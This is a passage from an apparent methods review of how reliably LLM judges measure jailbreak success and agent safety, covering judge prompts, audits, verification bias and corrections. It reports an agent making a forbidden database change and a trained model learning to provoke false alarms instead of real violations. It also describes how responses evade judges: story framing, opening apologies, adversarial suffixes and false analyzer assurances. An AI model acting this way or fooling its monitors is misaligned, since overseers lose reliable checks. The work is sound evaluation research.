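Scoring choices, such as the cutoff for counting a rating as a success, are applied after the judge has read the response. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more on the 1-to-5 scale as successes, the ASR was 4.6%. When they counted only ratings of 5, as some papers do, the same ratings gave an ASR of 1.3%, and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The cutoff hardly mattered for the 0-to-10 judge, whose ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

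How to fix a disagreement between judges depends on its cause. A better judge or a statistical correction can reduce errors, but neither can settle whether parody counts as misinformation. The evaluator has to decide that before anyone can say which labels are errors.

Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument formally, using measurement theory from the social sciences. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model:

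M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the success criterion, which labels any response correctly under a stated definition. D is the distribution of harmful requests that the evaluator cares about, and C is the set of conditions, such as what the attacker can access. Evaluators can't look up s, so they use a judge, J, in its place, even though they want to draw conclusions about s.

Chouldechova and colleagues require two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its own probability accurately. Two judges with different criteria violate the first condition, because each is a proxy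 for a different s. A judge that flags refusals violates the second, because J differs from s. A cutoff can violate either condition. Counting only ratings of 5 might reflect a deliberately strict criterion or an unexamined default.

A definition of an undesirable response can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an evaluator could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", and a program could apply that definition without error.

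### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Writing down a criterion doesn't guarantee stable labels either. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Half had the judge examine a response claim by claim, and the other half had it assess the response as a whole. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four combinations came in three wordings. The judge used each prompt to label six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 requests.

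For responses from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. At least one of those two figures must differ from the true rate under the shared definition by 12.1 points or more. Most of the variation came from wording. Among prompts with the same structure and the same approach to personas, the rate differed by up to 20.1 points. The rate was 15.3% with a claim-by-claim prompt that called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator", and 33.3% with another that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" and had other small changes in phrasing.

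Other results were steadier. GPT-4.1's harmful rate varied by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts. But models in the middle of the ranking changed places. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% vs. 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%).

The harmful rate for requests to reproduce copyrighted text varied by 39.6 percentage points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. These requests make up a quarter of the set, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. Zhang had the LLM judge label the responses to them instead of using HarmBench's hash check. A definition based on actionable information fits bomb-making instructions much better than a paragraph from a novel, so it may have given the judge no clear rule for copyrighted text. Zhang had no human labels and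 says the results can't show which prompt is most accurate.

Judges that react to incidental phrasing can also ignore changes in the rule itself. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested how five models judged whether conduct complied with regulations in 20 domains. Many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it with another or reversed its meaning.

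Some of that stability is harmless, since many cases have an obvious answer with or without the rule. The models responded much more often in cases where the rule decided the outcome. But a judge can score well on a validation set by relying on its default judgments, as long as they match the evaluator's criterion. The score is then weak evidence of how the judge would apply an unusual criterion, such as one that permits fiction about weapons but forbids a particular kind of financial advice.

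### Checking judges against a model and against people

Erez and colleagues measured how much the results of Garak, the attack tool, depend on its built-in judges. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's default judges labeled the responses, then Grok 4.1, a general language model, labeled them using one broad rubric. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. In the Misleading category they differed on 97%, so one of the judges must have been wrong on at least 48.5% of the responses in that category.

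A third model, GPT-5.2, then supplied reference labels for the 22 unstable categories. Garak's default judges matched these labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89%. In the Misleading category, the default judges matched only 2% of the labels. These figures measure agreement with another LLM judge, and GPT-5.2 also used a general rubric for attack success. Some of Grok's advantage may therefore come from the two language models judging responses similarly.

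To check GPT-5.2's labels, the first author labeled a random sample of 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. GPT-5.2 had 10 false alarms and 4 misses. If 7% of all its labels were wrong, correcting them could change the 17-point gap between Grok and the default judges by at most 14 points. Grok would still be ahead, but possibly by only 3 points, and this estimate relies on one person's labels.

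The results for single categories are less certain. The default judges did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, but in one of those the margin was only 0.3 points. Replacing the default judges in 17 categories gave an overall accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 89.3% for replacing them all. Erez and colleagues chose the order of replacement using the same labels that they used to measure the gain, so this small difference may not hold elsewhere. Replacing only the few worst judges gave a larger gain, raising accuracy to 81.9%, and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan.

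*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* used human labels to test judges of customer-service agents. The study ran 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change an airline's or a shop's database. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with a stored correct answer. Companies usually have no such answer for real conversations, so they have an LLM judge read the transcript.

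The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, labeled every conversation twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's scoring marked as failures.

Two people independently labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict, then resolved their disagreements. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. In one of these, the agent canceled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 when given shortened transcripts and 10 when given full ones. Getting the same verdict on repeated runs shows only that a judge has little random error, since it could be making the same mistake every time.

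GPT-4.1 mini still passed all 11 forbidden changes when given the policy document. The policy made a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. Without the policy, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had labeled correct in every respect.

A simple rule caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55. The rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred, so it needs no language model. But someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the rule can't tell whether the agent made the right change. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people said the agent had mishandled the decision to change data.

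Eleven forbidden changes is also a small sample. Within ordinary sampling error, a judge that passes all eleven could still catch as many as about 24% of such cases in the long run. And the two annotators were the study's author and a colleague from the same organization.

LLM judges of agents can be too strict as well as too lenient. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to provoke policy violations in agents, compared an LLM judge with human labels on 207 cases. The judge flagged 159 of them and people flagged 42. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. During one training run, the number of flagged violations of a critical policy rose from 133 to 302, while a fixed rule that checked for the same violation confirmed none. The model being trained had apparently learned to provoke false alarms instead of violations.

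### Restyling an output

A judge's errors can also change when only the style of an output changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labeled responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. Rewriting could have removed the harmful details, but a person who labeled the rewritten responses agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

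The story versions caused the most trouble. Each cell in the table gives the rate for the original responses and then for the stories.

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

On this set, the HarmBench classifier would label 55% of the original responses as harmful but only 39% of the stories, although 50% of each are harmful. An evaluator comparing an ordinary attack with one that asks for a story could mistake that drop for better safety. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. The percentages are rough because each miss rate comes from 50 harmful responses, so the 24-point increase in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate amounts to 12 responses.

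Nobody designed these rewrites to fool a judge, and text that an attacker writes for that purpose can cause far more misses.

Apologies have a similar effect on some LLM judges, perhaps because refusals often begin with one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied 11 models that compare two responses and pick the safer one or declare a tie. They paired each response with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology and a refusal. In one example, the apology and refusal are followed by the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

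Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treated the two versions as equally safe, so a good judge should have declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo instead favored the version with the apology by a net 97%. Most of the other judges also favored it, by 39% to 83%. Command R favored the version without the apology by 49%, and Command R Plus nearly always declared a tie.

This test exaggerates the practical effect, because the apology is the only difference between the two versions. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every response from one model. That model's win rate moved by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points.

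The experiment also weakens a common argument for trusting a judge, which is that it agrees with human labels. If most safe responses in a human-labeled set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less affected by these superficial features. All the judges they tested date from 2024 or earlier, as do the four in *Know Thy Judge*, so current judges may show smaller or different effects.

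### Changing what surrounds the output

Many judge prompts contain a list of rules, and the length of the list can change how a judge applies each one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges on 500 conversations using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. Each judge applied the rules one at a time and then all together.

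Verdicts changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always became more lenient when the judge saw the full list. In one conversation, a user asked whether a 10-year-old could safely take melatonin to sleep, and the model suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as being concise, but some involved rules that OpenAI ranks among its most important, including one about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy.

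When the judges had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the rule verdicts. The change therefore came from how they applied each rule, not from how they combined the results.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation s when:

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s)

Y_C(s) is the verdict on the full list, and the right-hand side is the strictest verdict on any single rule. A violation counts as 1, an unsure verdict as ½ and no violation as 0. The share of inconsistent conversations rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

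Part of that rise may occur because each separate rule adds another chance of a false alarm, as each repeated try does. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per rule and errors were independent, a judge would wrongly find at least one violation in 44% of conversations that break none of the 57 rules. The strictest single verdict could therefore be too strict, though the verdict on the full list could also be too lenient. Liao and colleagues had no reference labels to settle this. They note that courts often interpret one provision in light of others, so some change in meaning may be legitimate.

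Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to make its overall verdicts match its verdicts on single rules, and its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. But they consider it equally valid to train the single-rule verdicts to match the overall ones, which would make the judge just as consistent but more lenient. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions also helped. With two revised lists, 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went the other way.

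LLM judges of code often read notes from a static analyzar along with the code, and these notes can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how judges respond to false notes. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable version and its patched version, so the patch supplied the reference labels. Their own analyzer listed the risky operations in each function and the checks that protected them. They then falsified some of the notes, reporting a missing check as present or an existing check as missing.

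The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. The two worst-affected models in the study lost 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. With false alarms in the notes, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the patched functions, up from 67% with true notes.

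The models' written answers suggest why. When a note claimed that a check was missing, deepseek-chat usually looked for the check and found it, but when a note claimed that a check was present, it often repeated the claim without verifying it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so its main problem was that it hadn't verified the claims.

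Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts toward its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. A positive A means that false assurances are more persuasive than false alarms. Before testing seven new models, Liu and Gao predicted in writing that the average A would be positive. The average was 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven models showed the effect. Believing false assurances lowers the judge's sensitivity, which reduces the reported share of vulnerable code.

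Changing the instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions where Liu and Gao had first tried it. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, an increase that could have been due to chance. They had more success with a separate step in which the model checked every note against the code and then saw which ones the code contradicted. On functions held back for a final test, this step raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

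The experiment used invented errors and functions isolated from their programs, so production analyzers may mislead models more or less often. But in the two configurations that received every true note, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and the interval included zero. Adding unverified notes therefore exposed the models to false assurances for little measurable benefit.

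## Audits that check both flagged and unflagged outputs

When judges disagree, some of their labels must be wrong, but comparing the judges doesn't show which ones. An evaluator can find out with an audit, in which people label a sample of both flagged and unflagged outputs. The reviewers don't see the judge's verdicts, so they can't simply go along with them. The evaluator then compares their labels with the judge's to find false alarms among the flagged outputs and misses among the unflagged ones.

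### Drawing the sample

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it contains few harmful outputs when harm is rare. In the running example, a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 outputs would include about 10 harmful ones, and auditors would have to estimate the judge's sensitivity from those alone.

Some evaluators therefore use a stratified sample, drawing separately from the flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose reviewers label all 78 flagged outputs in the example and a random 78 of the 922 unflagged ones. They would find 40 harmful outputs in the flagged group and, on average, about one in the other. Without weighting, these labels give a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, when the true figures are 80% and 4%. The evaluator can correct this by counting each unflagged output in the sample about 12 times, since it represents about 12 in the full set.

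Weighting can't help if the sample contains no misses. In this example, there is a 41% chance that none of the judge's ten misses would be among the 78 sampled unflagged outputs, in which case its sensitivity would look perfect.

### Four judges on 596 responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) audited four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, using the majority vote of three people as the reference label. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small open LLMs that could run on a single free GPU. The counts and reported rates in the table follow from the paper's precision and sensitivity figures.

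| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | Misses (of 270) | False alarms (of 326) | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | | | 45.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 7 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 95 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 223 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 254 | 2 | 3.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four judges, but it missed 223 of the 270 harmful responses. An audit of only the responses it flagged would have made it look like the best judge.

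Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. For the classifier, this lowers the rate from 52.9% to 44.1%, which is close to the human figure because the classifier missed little. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, which is further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the adjustment can't correct for low sensitivity. Precision also depends on prevalence, so evaluators need to measure it on the data they are reporting.

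The results favor the classifier, but its developers built this validation set to test it. Gao also didn't tune the LLM judges' prompts, which required one-word answers, so the prompts may have caused some of the judges' misses.

Even a well-measured sensitivity can drop sharply when someone writes text to fool the judge. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around the harmful content, such as an opening refusal or a claim that the text came from a novel. At least one of four such additions reversed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the LLM judges' correct flags, though the 100% comes from only 16 responses. The figure for the classifier was 3.4%, but an attack that used the classifier's weights to compute a misleading suffix reversed 21 of 30 correct flags.

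Two people checked 80 of the altered responses to make sure that they were still harmful and that the judges had been misled. They agreed on 75, and a review of the other five found harmful content in all of them. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one of the annotators too.

### Newer and larger judges

Newer small models have similar problems. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B as yes-or-no judges. On human-labeled HarmBench responses, the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, while refusal-phrase matching scored 0.74.

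The three models also erred in different directions under the same prompt. On another human-labeled set, Qwen and Ministral missed 74% and 82% of the responses that gave substantial help with a harmful request, but flagged almost no plain refusals. Gemma missed only 30% of the helpful responses but flagged 38% of the plain refusals. For one attack, the reported attack success rate was 6% with Qwen as the judge and 88% with Gemma. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the judges scored different responses, and some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how often the attack succeeded.

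Larger closed models can do much better on the HarmBench responses. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores with the number of human annotators, from 0 to 3, who had labeled each of the 596 responses harmful. Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the average error was 0.098 for GPT-4.1 and 0.105 for GPT-4o. Gao's weakest judge gave the wrong verdict on 43% of the responses, an average error of 0.43 against the majority label.

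Model size alone didn't keep error low, however. GPT-4.1's average error rose to 0.436 when Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the grading instructions in more detail. An average error also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and both GPT models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

*AI Security Leaderboard* used a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, for all three of its evaluators. On 600 human-labeled responses, the evaluators had a miss rate of 23.6%, and the published figures imply a precision of about 96%. They did far better than Gao's LLM judges, though the responses and criteria were different.

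The actual miss rate may be higher. Two-thirds of the audited responses came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a sample balanced between flagged and unflagged attempts. If the judge flagged fewer than half of all attempts on those models, the audit underrepresented unflagged responses, and therefore the judge's misses.

This leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal only if the judge flags more than 75% of the responses in some domain, so misses can keep a working jailbreak from counting. The judge missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% and wouldn't count. They can't have been spread that evenly, since the leaderboard found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but it may well have overlooked others.

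### Validation studies inside larger papers

Many audits only support a paper's other results, so they get a page in an appendix. Three of these audits show how much the details matter.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) presents a defense that strengthens a model's internal refusal signal. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to measure how often attacks still succeeded. Two people labeled 300 responses, seeing only the request and the response. The researchers dropped 34 responses because the two couldn't settle on a label, and removing the hardest cases tends to make a judge look better.

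The researchers had saved the judge's individual verdicts for only 97 of the remaining responses, all from one model, Falcon-Mamba. The judge agreed with the human labels on 94.8% of them, and all five errors were false alarms. The reported kappa of 0.90 implies that about half of the 97 were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged roughly one safe response in ten. It missed no harmful responses, but there were fewer than 60 of them, so its true miss rate could still plausibly be about 5%.

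In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the judge erred in the opposite direction, under-reporting harm. The paper tests a training method that orders examples from easy to hard, and uses GPT-4o-mini to label the trained models' responses. Two of the authors labeled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93.0% of the responses, missing 13 harmful ones and wrongly flagging one. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, agreed with them on only 82.0%.

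Kumar and colleagues argue that these misses make their results conservative. The reported harmful rate on three benchmarks was 23.5% after standard training and 9.9% after their training method, a gap of 13.6 points. If the judge missed the same share of harmful responses in both groups, the true gap would be larger. But the audit found that 13% of unflagged responses were harmful. If that percentage held in both groups, the true rates would be about 33.2% and 21.5%, and the gap would shrink to 11.7 points. The new method would still have the lower harmful rate, but that rate would be more than twice the reported one. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each training method would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

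In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested how three models responded to harmful requests phrased in different tenses in English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 1,440 responses, and two human experts labeled 270 of them. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, but both rates appear to use the wrong denominator.

The judge matched the human labels on 234 of the 270 responses, so it made 36 errors. According to the paper, 26 of these were misses, which leaves 10 false alarms. Dividing 26 and 10 by all 270 responses gives the published 9.6% and 3.7%. The correct denominators are the number of harmful responses for misses and the number of safe responses for false alarms.

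The paper doesn't state those two totals, but they follow from its reported precision of 94.4%. The 10 false alarms were 5.6% of the flags, so there were about 178 flags, of which 168 were correct. Adding the 26 misses gives about 194 harmful responses and leaves 76 safe ones. The miss rate is therefore 26/194, or 13.4%, and the false-alarm rate is 10/76, or 13.2%. Rounding in the published precision could change either rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

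With both error rates near 13%, the judge understates attack success rates above about 50% and overstates those below it. Said and Sani describe the judge as rarely too strict and call their success rates lower bounds, which is true only of the higher rates. In the audited sample, for example, the judge flagged about 66% of responses, while people labeled about 72% harmful. The Rogan-Gladen correction raises the success rate for past-tense requests from 84.4% to about 97% but lowers the rate for future-tense requests from 42.8% to about 40%. These corrected rates assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both tenses, which the audit didn't test.

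### Why the direction of the errors matters

Two judges can miss the same number of harmful responses and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs). *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compared GPT-4 and keyword matching with the majority label of three experts on 100 responses. Its published error rates imply that each judge missed 5 of the 38 responses the experts labeled harmful, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 3 harmless responses and keyword matching wrongly flagged 33. GPT-4 would therefore report an ASR of 36% and keyword matching 66%, compared with 38% from the experts' labels.

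Counting too many successful attacks makes a new attack look stronger than it is, while counting too few does the same for a new defense. The false alarms that Bosco and Srinivasan found therefore make it more believable that few attacks succeed against their defense, but the same errors would be a serious problem for a paper announcing a new jailbreak. Human audits in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar tendency in the classifier WildGuard, which labeled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals.

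Davis and colleagues deliberately built a judge that under-counts successful attacks. It infers the request from the response alone, then checks whether the inferred request matches the original better than several similar decoys do. This nearly eliminated errors on refusals, but the judge often missed responses that did help with the request. A high attack success rate (ASR) from such a judge is therefore strong evidence that an attack works. A low ASR is only weak evidence that a model is safe, and Davis and colleagues warn against using the judge alone to certify safety.

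A judge's errors are easier to allow for when they consistently go in one direction than when they affect one system more than another. Bosco and Srinivasan compared their defense with CAST, an earlier method that also alters a model's internal activity when it detects a harmful prompt. Under role-play attacks, the attack success rate based on Llama Guard's labels was 100% for CAST and 30% for the new defense. But CAST had reduced most responses to repetitive nonsense, which Llama Guard still labeled harmful, and only 7% passed a coherence check.

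If incoherent text can't help an attacker, role-play attacks succeeded against CAST at most about 7% of the time, and CAST blocked more of them than the new defense did. Bosco and Srinivasan disclose the breakdown, and making a model produce incoherent text is a drawback in a defense. Even so, false alarms on CAST's outputs may have reversed the comparison between the two defenses.

### When an audit's results don't carry over

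The agreement figures come from small groups of responses, and the error rates from even smaller ones. In Said and Sani's audit, the corrected false-alarm rate rests on about 76 safe responses, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 23%. An error rate for a single model or type of attack would be much less certain.

The choice of annotators also limits what an audit can establish. Kumar and colleagues used two of their own authors as annotators, and *AI Security Leaderboard* used members of its own team. Hiding the judge's verdicts prevents annotators from copying them, but people who helped design an evaluation may share its assumptions about what counts as harm. If they do, high agreement with the judge shows that it applies the team's standard, which outsiders might not accept.

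A bigger problem arises when researchers audit a judge on one model and rely on it for another. The 97 responses with saved verdicts in Bosco and Srinivasan's audit all came from Falcon-Mamba, but the paper uses the judge on several other models. On one of them, RWKV-6, the judge's verdicts gave an attack success rate of 32.3% in a control condition. The human raters labeled 17 responses from that condition and found only one successful attack. If the true rate were 32.3%, the chance of finding at most one would be about 1%.

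The judge didn't over-count in every condition. When the researchers removed RWKV-6's refusal signal, the success rate was 54.7% by the judge's labels and 60.7% by human labels in a sample of 28, a difference small enough to be chance. The effect of removing the signal was 22 points by the judge's labels and 55 points by the human labels.

*AI Security Leaderboard* has a similar gap. Its audit covered Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but of these only Gemini appears in its main results, alongside Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result depends on the judge not missing many successful attacks on those two models. The audit of their predecessors is weak evidence of that, because attacks on those models rarely succeeded, so a random sample would contain few successes for the judge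 to miss.

A judge may also treat models from its own family differently. Said and Sani had GPT-4o check 150 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. Both judges rated 40.0% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18.0% safe. Said and Sani attribute the gap to the Gemini judge favoring a related model. If the 150 responses were split evenly among the three models they tested, the gap is four responses out of 50. Those responses have no human labels, so GPT-4o could equally have been too strict.

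## Audits in which people review only flagged outputs

Many evaluators have people check only the flagged outputs, because reading unflagged ones is slow and turns up few misses. In the running example, about half of the flagged outputs are harmful, while reviewers would read about 92 unflagged outputs for every miss they found. Checking only flagged outputs gives no information about misses.

### Verification bias

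Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias." It arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another in which 26% of 145 studies had it without their authors recognizing it.

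*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan and some then have a biopsy.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the data leave out most of the cases the scan missed.

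In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that assumes the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found disease, which implies 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans. The correction lowers the sensitivity to 57% (67 out of 117) and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

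For a judge, the corrected sensitivity is:

Se = (F × p) / (F × p + U × q)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and p and q are the shares of reviewed flagged and unflagged outputs that people label harmful. The formula weights the two groups as in a stratified sample. If nobody has reviewed any unflagged outputs, q is unknown and the formula can't be used. Ignoring the unflagged outputs amounts to setting q to zero, which gives every judge a sensitivity of 100%.

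Reviewing a few unflagged outputs may not be enough either. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive examination, mostly people with high test results. They measured the test's quality by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The true AUC was 0.75, and the corrected estimates were close to that on average, but the middle 95% ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study that gave everyone the definitive examination could be about as precise with 100 people.

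### Multiplying the rate by the precision

In the running example, reviewers who check all 78 flagged outputs confirm 40 of them, which gives a sound figure of 51% for the judge's precision. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such figures remain unbiased when only the test result determines which cases get checked. They can become biased if other information also affects the choice, for example if reviewers skip flagged outputs that are long or hard to read.

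Precision scaling, which Gao recommends, then multiplies the reported rate by the precision. In the example, this gives 7.8% × 51% = 4.0%, which is below the true rate of 5%. The product falls short because it equals:

r × precision = Se × π

Multiplying the judge's flag rate by its precision gives the share of all outputs that are both harmful and flagged. If the human labels are right, this precision-scaled rate can't be higher than the true rate of harmful outputs, and it is lower whenever the judge misses any. It is a good estimate only if the judge has high sensitivity, which a review of only flagged outputs can't establish.

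Precision scaling can also hide a difference between two models. In the earlier comparison of Model A and Model B, the judge flagged 40 harmful outputs from each, although Model A had produced 50 and Model B 100. A perfect review of every flag would give both models a precision-scaled rate of 4.0%.

Reviewers who check only flagged outputs can still compare the sensitivity of two judges run on the same outputs. If they check everything that either judge flags, and confirm 40 of the first judge's flags and 30 of the second's, then the second judge is 75% as sensitive as the first. The total number of harmful outputs is unknown, so neither judge's own sensitivity can be calculated, but the total is the same for both judges and cancels out of the ratio.

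### The cost of finding misses

Suppose reviewers in the running example also read 200 of the 922 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, to estimate the number of misses. This more than triples their work, and on average they would find about two of the ten misses. The 95% interval for a rate of 2 in 200 is 0.1% to 3.6%, or about 1 to 33 misses among the 922.

The reviewers have already found two harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the judge's sensitivity can be no higher than 95%, and it could be as low as 55%. The true rate of harm could be anywhere from 4.2% to 7.3%. That range is wide, but reviewing only the flagged outputs would have given no upper limit.

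Outside AI safety, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed both flagged and accepted claims from a system in which one language model answers medical questions and another checks each claim against cardiology guidelines. People audited all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flagged claims were errors by the answering model, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. A physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims, which gave an estimated error rate of 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

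Masimov and colleagues call this 3.2% a miss rate, but it is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. A miss rate is the share of wrong claims that the checker accepted, and the two figures can differ greatly when errors are rare. In the running example, only 1.1% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, yet the judge misses 20% of the harmful outputs. In the medical study, a single run of the system caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the genuine errors.

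### Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs

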